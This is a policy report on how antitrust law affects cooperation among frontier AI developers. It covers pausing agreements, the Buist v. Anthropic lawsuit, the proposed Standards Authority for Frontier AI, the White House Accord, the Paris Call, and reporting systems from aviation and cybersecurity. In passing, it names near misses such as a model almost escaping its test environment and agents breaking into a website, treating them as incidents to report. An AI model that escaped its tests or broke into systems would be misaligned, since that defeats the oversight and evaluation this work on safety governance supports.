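Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, so there is no agreement to challenge. In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to report failures and to stop certain work until it is safe to continue. One developer's failed test then obliges the others to hold back products. Felstead thinks this could count as an agreement to restrict output, which is ordinarily illegal per se.

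In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells B to pause if A's model fails. A and B have no contract with each other, but A's failure still reduces B's output. The auditor's independence and a test with no room for discretion would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. But that argument looks weak if B signed only because A and C were signing too, since a court could easily treat the separate contracts as one agreement.

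The fourth version is a law that requires companies to pause. Companies that stop to comply with it are not conspiring, so antitrust law no longer prevents a pause.

Sharing a test result therefore becomes an agreement to restrict output when the recipient gives up its freedom to decide how to respond. B can receive A's result, read A's published policy on pausing and then decide on its own to stop, at fairly low legal risk. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a court could infer an unwritten agreement if every warning led to a meeting and then to matching pauses.

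The private pause with the least legal risk is also the weakest for safety, because B has little reason to stop if C might carry on and take its customers. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) observes that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for breaking ranks would make a pause work. These features would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

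Holland & Knight give "capability checkpoints" as an example of the same problem. Under these, a model that showed a certain ability would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could continue. They think a court would view companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timelines.

A court may reject an agreement to pause even if it considers the safety reasons for it and they are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies that pause together have to make a very similar argument, that competition itself is the danger. Companies that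 pool tests can make a better one, because the tests help each of them compete by selling a safer product.

Felstead sees some room to argue that AI is different. A badly designed bridge mostly harms the people who use it, while an AI catastrophe could harm huge numbers of people who never bought anything from the developer. A judge might give that some weight, but a company would have to rely on that argument before knowing which judge would hear its case.

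### A lawsuit made of public statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want the court to stop the alleged agreement and award triple damages to everyone in their class.

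The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's essay as the proposal, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work as confirmation. They have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. Stan notes that they do not claim the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs also argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

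The case looks weak on the public evidence. Lehane confirmed joint work on AI risks, not a joint decision to slow down, and several executives can support an idea without promising each other to carry it out. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost, and they would struggle to put a value on a model that nobody built or prove that it would have arrived sooner. The case still matters for test sharing because, if a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal records of what the companies discussed in those weeks. Engineers who had only compared hacking tests might then have to hand over their messages and explain them under oath.

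The lawsuit also discourages companies from asking what the law allows. If a public question about legality can be used as evidence of guilt, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to ask privately or not at all.

### What each remedy would protect

Exemptions and guidance are often discussed together, but they offer very different protection. An exemption is a statute that places certain conduct outside antitrust law. Guidance only explains how an agency plans to use its powers, so it can't stop anyone else from suing.

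| Remedy | Status | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | In force | Per se treatment of joint research; triple damages, if the parties notify the agencies | Lawsuits under the rule of reason; agreements to pause |
| Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act | A draft from May 2025 | Antitrust liability for sharing information or help about a serious model risk | Federal court orders against anticompetitive conduct; disputes over what counts as a risk |
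| Revived collaboration guidelines | Under revision | Uncertainty about how the federal agencies would judge a plan | Private and state lawsuits; changes of policy |
| Business review letter | Available on request | Uncertainty about the Justice Department's view of one plan | All other plaintiffs; a later change of mind |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law to help American companies do research together. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason in both state and federal antitrust cases. Ventures that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit damages to the actual loss. If a court found that a joint testing project had cost customers $100 million, the companies would owe that amount if they had notified the agencies, instead of the usual $300 million. They may also recover their legal fees if they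 win.

The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing models and exchanging research information, so it probably covers pooled tests and many kinds of cross-testing. But the Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to people making or performing a contract, and two engineers swapping tests over email may not have a contract. The Act excludes exchanges about prices or marketing that the research does not reasonably require, and any agreement that restricts what a member sells. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for safety pauses with narrow triggers, a time limit and outside review.

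The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act would go further in protecting information sharing. Exchanging information or assistance about a frontier model risk would not violate antitrust law if the purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. The draft follows a 2015 exemption that Congress created for sharing cybersecurity information. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would work well for sharing vulnerabilities and tests, but it is much less clear that an agreement to stop developing models would count as "assistance". A company could also try to pass off a release date as risk information. Courts would have to decide what the parties' real purpose was.

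Guidance would be quicker than an exemption. The two agencies published guidelines on collaborations among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. They opened a joint inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress. Ferguson, the FTC chair, opposes an exemption, but he voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he does not necessarily oppose new guidance.

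The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would help frontier developers. The market-share zone probably wouldn't, but the research zone might help two companies working together. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could point to Google, Meta and xAI as three other developers that build safety tests. It would be harder to find three for an exchange among all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. New guidelines could avoid the need to count substitutes by stating that the agencies will judge joint safety testing under the rule of reason, and by listing what companies should leave out.

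A business review letter covers a single plan. Companies describe what they want to do, and the Justice Department replies that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead thinks labs may have avoided the procedure because a refusal to say would leave them more worried than before, with the government now aware of their plans. Even a favourable letter does not bind the department permanently. The procedure would still require the companies to write down exactly what they will share, which would help them defend themselves later.

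### The lawsuits Washington can't stop

Private plaintiffs bring most US antitrust cases, and state attorneys general can sue too. Neither needs permission from the Justice Department or the FTC. Courts may find federal guidance persuasive, but it does not bind them.

States could still bring an antitrust case against an AI company that has a favourable letter from the federal government. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the ticket seller Live Nation, but a group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict in April. A new California ban on unlawful monopolisation will also give enforcers a separate basis for action from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). That law would matter most if a dominant company used a safety standard to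 keep others out.

Companies that operate in Europe must also follow EU competition law. In a discussion of pricing algorithms, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU enforcers do not have to prove a formal agreement, because a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough. An American waiver would not change that. EU law automatically allows some joint research between competitors, but the companies would need to check that their project met the conditions for this.

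### Is fear of the law the real obstacle?

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) makes the strongest case that uncertainty does harm even if most safety cooperation is legal, arguing that the mere perception of a threat can keep risk-averse companies from cooperating. The invented example of five developers sharing the cost of a test suite shows why this is plausible. Each developer gained 2, but if each also faced a 5% chance of a lawsuit that cost it 50 to fight, the expected cost would be 2.5 and they would all refuse. They would refuse even if they were certain to win, because they would still have to pay to fight the lawsuit. The public would have benefited from the better test but has no say in the decision.

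Some evidence fits this account. Antitrust uncertainty reportedly limited the distillation exchange between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When Semafor asked Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, about that exchange in April 2026, he declined to discuss it specifically but said information sharing in AI was "certainly something that we monitor". That answer would not reassure a company's lawyers. Felstead also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have kept their 2025 cross-tests to public models for fear of regulators. That is possible, but they also had a commercial reason that would have been enough to explain the choice.

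Opponents of an exemption point out that most useful cooperation is already legal. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He also denied that companies have to coordinate to deliver safe products. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or untested products. On this view, a company that thinks its model is unsafe should fix it or hold it back, whatever its competitors do.

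Suspicion of the request for an antitrust waiver crosses party lines. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology firms and some lawmakers worry a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that regulation would crush new companies that cannot afford to comply.

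The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption and favoured guidance or review letters instead. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can withdraw it when technology changes, while a statute may stay in force after it stops being useful. At least one would have accepted an exemption because they saw open coordination without one as a slippery slope.

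One panellist objected that antitrust agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all. The panellist argued that they have no expertise in whether a model could help build a weapon, and that if they accept safety as an excuse for less competition, other industries will cite their own worthy causes. The panellist added that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid this kind of weighing. The objection is persuasive for an agreement to pause, and it favours a law passed by elected politicians over a private deal that enforcers tolerate. Amodei seems to hold a similar view. A passage of the September essay quoted by The American Conservative calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow down, partly because it would bind those that refuse to cooperate.

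The opponents of an exemption have the better legal argument about sharing tests, since pooling questions or reporting a jailbreak is probably legal now. But Felstead is more convincing about how companies behave, because a lawyer has little reason to accept any legal risk when the client loses nothing by declining. Guidance that named those activities would ease some of the fear without letting companies agree to slow down. It would not stop private lawsuits, so companies would still have reason to use the 1984 research law, which reduces what a plaintiff can win.

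The developers could also test their claim that the law is holding them back by asking the Justice Department to approve one limited project, such as a shared set of hacking tests that each company runs on its own models. The project would not include launch dates or promises about what happens after a failure. If the department refused to approve even that, the case for a statute covering safety information would be much stronger.

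## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Rival developers can avoid sharing sensitive facts with each other by giving their tests and results to an intermediary they all trust. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In the same autumn, many of the largest developers also signed one or both of two government-backed pledges, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

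### From a federal plan to a private one

SAFA grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. He proposed that the US create a standards body for frontier models, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that regulates US stockbrokers. Developers would share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test for dangers such as hacking, help with biological weapons and deception. The body would write the tests with developers at first, then later build its own and keep them secret from developers. Once the process had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass before release in the US.

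*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the notice period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days. Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could hand over its model the day before launch, leaving testers almost no time to find anything.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. According to Kahn, the White House was reviewing a version that would put the body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also oversees FINRA.

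That version stalled. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

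The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun talking before Amodei's essay of 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

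As of early December, SAFA still appears to be only a plan. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but neither the three companies nor any major news organisation is known to have confirmed it. OpenAI's statement shows the project is real, but most of the details, including the name, come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

### The work it would take on

SAFA would have four main tasks, according to Asianet Newsable: supporting outside organisations that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, setting qualifications for independent auditors, and defining what developers' voluntary safety promises mean in practice. The last task could be useful because many companies' safety frameworks are vague.

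None of these tasks requires a member to share a test. Accounts of the plan also do not specify who would receive the incident reports. If the reports went only to SAFA, it could spot the same kind of accident occurring at several developers, but it could not do so if a guideline merely standardised reports to governments.

The working group has considered some well-known people for SAFA's leadership, including the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as chair, though 李 notes that it had not yet approached everyone on its lists. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know a great deal about testing models, but they would have conflicts of interest because SAFA might have to decide whether METR qualifies as an auditor and whether OpenAI has met its standards.

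### How rivals could share through SAFA

The policy analyst Dean Ball made a general case for private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could hire experts and revise their standards faster than a government agency can. The government would supervise these bodies instead of inspecting each model.

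A body of this kind could also make it routine for an outsider to run one developer's private test on a rival's model. Suppose developer A gives SAFA a better hacking test than developer B has. SAFA sets the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget that every tester must use, and an auditor it has approved runs the test on B's unreleased model. B receives the full results and can fix any problems the test finds, while A sees only the rating that SAFA publishes after B releases the model.

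This arrangement would also save work, since each model would need only one review instead of one from every rival developer. The scores would be easier to compare than those developers produce themselves, because every model would be given the same test under the same settings.

A developer still needs a reason to give away its best test. SAFA could make this a condition of membership or pay for tests out of members' fees, but the companies have not announced either plan. The legal protection Ball proposes would be a strong incentive, but only a legislature could grant it, and SAFA would start without government involvement.

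In July, three former officials and policy specialists, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, addressed the secrecy problem in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They proposed three tiers of disclosure: ratings that anyone can see, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They warned that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. METR already faces this risk on a smaller scale.

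Using an intermediary doesn't make every exchange legal. Passing on a launch date through SAFA would harm competition as much as sending it directly. Hassabis's essay also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers. That would revive the dispute over an antitrust waiver, which is a reason to keep SAFA's testing work separate from any discussion of the pace of development.

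### FINRA has the law behind it

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Securities Exchange Act gives it the authority to do this. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a firm it expels loses most of its business.

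| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC | Federal oversight | None at the start |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Voluntary, then a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Testing | Examines member firms | Tests models itself, with federal agencies for national security | Supports outside testers; may also test |
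| Sanctions | Fines and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not announced |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |

SEC supervision also gives securities self-regulators some protection from antitrust lawsuits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's authority over the exchange's fixed commission rates shielded the rates from antitrust law, although price fixing is normally illegal per se. SAFA could not use that argument without a government supervisor. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. That authority was meant for securities markets, so extending it to AI models would probably require an act of Congress.

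Even with these powers, FINRA has many critics. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not apply its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages to any firm in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but that interest doesn't easily explain why FINRA labeled no firms.

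FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues still worry that public governors can develop conflicts of interest. They compare industry-funded AI testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. They propose letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the standards that define a safe model. This is a good division, because companies benefit from better tools however strict the standards are. But they don't say who would pay for the standards.

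SAFA is unlikely to punish its members more firmly than FINRA does. It could still be useful without punishing anyone, because auditors produce better evidence when they agree on the number of attempts and the computing budget, even if membership is voluntary. But only a government could stop a developer that fails an audit and launches anyway.

At least one of SAFA's founders seems to agree. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would have the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. Hassabis replies to critics of voluntary testing that it should quickly become compulsory once the tests work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory. Hassabis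 gave no timetable, and the loss of federal support makes it harder to promise one.

### Who would write the tests

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel under the guise of safety. He asked who writes the safety rules and whose interests they protect, but did not object to such rules in themselves. Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits that position.

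The founders could unintentionally write a standard that suits their own products. Hassabis anticipates some of this in his essay. He proposes giving open-source representatives seats on the board, letting any organisation qualify as a frontier developer by reaching the benchmark scores, and exempting smaller models from start-ups and universities. These provisions would protect a start-up well, at least until its models reached the frontier. They would do less for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hassabis expects developers to help fix critical flaws found after release, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The board seats would not change that, and nobody has confirmed that SAFA will include them.

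李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models reach its thresholds. This spares them some early work, but they might later have to follow tests their competitors designed. It would be better to give them a vote on the standards before anyone has to meet them.

SAFA's work would also overlap with CAISI's. Some members of the working group think CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to run extra evaluations. CAISI's budget is small, and it could use the help. But SAFA could not replace CAISI's classified testing, and a developer tested by both might give more attention to the more lenient one. The simplest division would be for SAFA to set common methods for private auditors and leave national security tests to CAISI.

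The overlap with the Frontier Model Forum is harder to justify. All three founders belong to the Forum, which already passes warnings between them. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry without solving the problem. The founders may want a body that can do more than the Forum, including testing. They may also want a board without Meta because Zuckerberg opposed the federal version, although no report gives that as a reason.

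Foreign governments may not accept SAFA's standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide what counts as safe, and propose reserving seats for allied governments. According to Stan, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September, two days before news of SAFA broke.

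### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to assign an internal team to check those controls, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them. The internal team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board.

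A signatory therefore has to show its controls to one outsider, but the quoted text contains no promise to send the findings to a regulator, a rival or the public. The companies also agree to meet to set standards and best practices. These meetings are the only exchange between competitors in the accord, and no company has to share a test or a result at them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things.

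The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force set some on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
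| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary. The companies are due to choose their auditors by the end of December, but the audits have no deadline, so a company could receive its first report a year later without breaking its pledge. SAFA may not exist by the end of December to decide who is qualified, and a company that already has an auditor it likes has a reason to favour qualifications which that auditor meets.

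Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators and may count them towards meeting the deadline. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so the two developers might have to hire another evaluator if the White House interprets "hire" literally.

### The Paris Call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments, companies and researchers on 9 November, and the meeting produced the Paris Call. According to BetaKit, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies signed it. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists Microsoft. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, although the US treasury secretary attended.

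Its signatories promise to share much more than the signatories of the White House Accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a common public repository. Developers will also tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and make it easier for qualified independent experts to test the models.

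| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| What signatories promise to share | Access for an auditor, and the findings of the auditor and internal team | Non-sensitive test results, known risks and warnings of serious incidents |
| With whom | A committee of the company's own board | The public, for results and risks; no recipient named for incident warnings |
| Dates | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None reported |

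In their joint tests, the government institutes found that scores mean little without the settings used to produce them. A repository like this could help if its standard format recorded attempts, tools and computing budgets. A small institute could then compare models it had no money to test. However, the repository would hold only results, so a developer that wanted to run the same test would still need the questions.

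If each developer decides which of its results are too sensitive to publish, it can withhold an embarrassing score on the grounds that the score would help attackers, and sometimes that will be true. An outside evaluator could check those decisions, as could the international network of institutes, whose work the signatories plan to use.

The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to study a new mechanism for international cooperation on them. Until they create that mechanism, companies that signed the call have no new place to send a warning. The French group CeSIA says the call lacks the power to compel compliance, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI could begin putting the call into practice by adding their next evaluation results to the repository, without waiting for Google or the US government to sign.

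## How other industries protect and pay those who hand over safety data

The Paris Call asks developers to publish test results and warn of serious incidents, but its reported terms offer them no legal protection or payment for doing so. Some older systems offer one or the other. US aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes, and US cybersecurity law protects companies that warn each other about attacks. In Europe and the US, a chemicals firm that relies on a competitor's safety tests has to help pay for them.

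### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

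The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. Because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, it soon decided that the reports should go to NASA, which understood aviation but could not punish anyone. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that using NASA would keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA funds it, but NASA pays for the director so that the management stays independent.

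Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify a person, and they also remove company names (NASA, 2021). Staff destroy the original report after the analysis, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Fewer than a fifth of reports go into the database, which anyone can search.

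The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. It may still learn about the same mistake in another way, for example from a controller. It can then rule that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
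- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, with the names attached. The immunity was once broader, but in the late 1970s the FAA complained that it stopped the agency from enforcing its rules properly.

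ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has sent over 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews wouldn't think the area was in use.

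The number of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, and the FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The number is weaker evidence about safety. NASA does not verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and can't order anyone to act on an alert. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

An ASRS for evaluations could collect many near misses from AI developers, such as a model almost escaping its test environment. The most useful feature to copy is that the body that receives reports has no power to punish. A protected team inside the EU's AI Office would be a weaker version, because it would still answer to the same management as the enforcers. The 10-day reporting deadline would also work well, because it would give companies a reason to search their logs promptly.

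Anonymity would be much harder to copy, because NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who follows the news could name the developer in a report about agents breaking into a website that hosts AI models. If individual engineers filed reports, their identities would be easier to hide than their company's. Engineers also have no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend, so they would need protection against dismissal and lawsuits for breach of confidence.

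The FAA's conditions would need changes as well. A large developer runs far more tests than a pilot makes flights, and if one violation removed its protection for five years, it would have little reason to report anything during that time. A regulator would also have to decide whether an agent's deliberate break-in counts as inadvertent. The regulator could sensibly base that decision on what the developer's staff intended and should have foreseen, since it wants their reports.

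### What the 2015 cybersecurity law protects

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued the joint statement on cyber threats that officials may now update to cover AI. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, said the statement aimed to reduce uncertainty about antitrust law but did not address liability under privacy law. Venable, in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014), doubted that it would increase sharing much, because it contained no safe harbour and liability protection was a main reason companies had supported legislation.

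Congress provided that protection in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious website or an attacker's technique, and "defensive measures", which are ways of detecting or stopping an attack. The table is based on the Act's text in the U.S. Code.

| Area | Protection | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving the information | The company must follow the Act's rules, and usually has to send electronic reports to the government through a Homeland Security system |
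| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange the information and help each other deal with threats | They may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans, divide markets or organise boycotts |
| Public records | Federal, state and local governments must withhold the information from public-records requests | It must be an indicator or defensive measure shared under the Act |
| Privilege | Giving the information to the federal government waives no legal privilege or trade-secret protection | The company must designate commercial information if it wants the government to treat it as proprietary |
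| Regulatory use | Governments may not use the information to regulate or punish a company's lawful activities | It may inform new cybersecurity rules, and officials may use it against certain serious crimes |

Sharing under the Act is voluntary, but a company that shares must do so for a cybersecurity purpose. Before sharing an indicator, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does this. Companies must also protect the information from unauthorised access and follow any limits the sender puts on its use. The Act does not require a company to act on a warning it receives.

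The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, when it lapsed again. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) reports that a law signed on 3 February renewed it retroactively. Congress added a further extension to a temporary funding bill in September, according to *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026). Senator Rand Paul has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns.

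The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that, in early December, Congress also hadn't agreed on government funding, which runs out on the same day as the Act.

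Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the first lapse seemed to have little effect on sharing. Companies may have expected Congress to restore their protection, or perhaps much of the sharing never depended on it. A company considering a new exchange would have more reason to hesitate, because it can't assume that the next renewal will also be retroactive.

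The best figures on how companies use the Act come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government service that passes warnings between computers. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures for government and private participants combined.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
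|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 happened mainly because one federal participant stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The inspector general partly blamed the agency that runs the service for recruiting too little. In an earlier review, DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information, even as the number of participants grew.

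These figures leave out warnings that companies send each other directly, which the Act also protects. Brown credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telecoms companies. The inspector general's investigators approached 135 participants in the automated service, and all ten who answered found it useful. The service shows that companies may contribute very little even when they have legal protection. Any of them could receive everyone else's warnings for free, and the Act does not allow the government to withhold indicators from companies that send none.

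The Act's most valuable feature for AI is that it combines several protections. If a law exempted safety sharing only from antitrust rules, a developer that told an agency about a weak safeguard could still face a public-records request, a customer's lawsuit and a regulator's investigation. The draft law on frontier model risks borrows the Act's antitrust exemption, but developers would also need the other protections before they felt safe sending their worst test results to a government.

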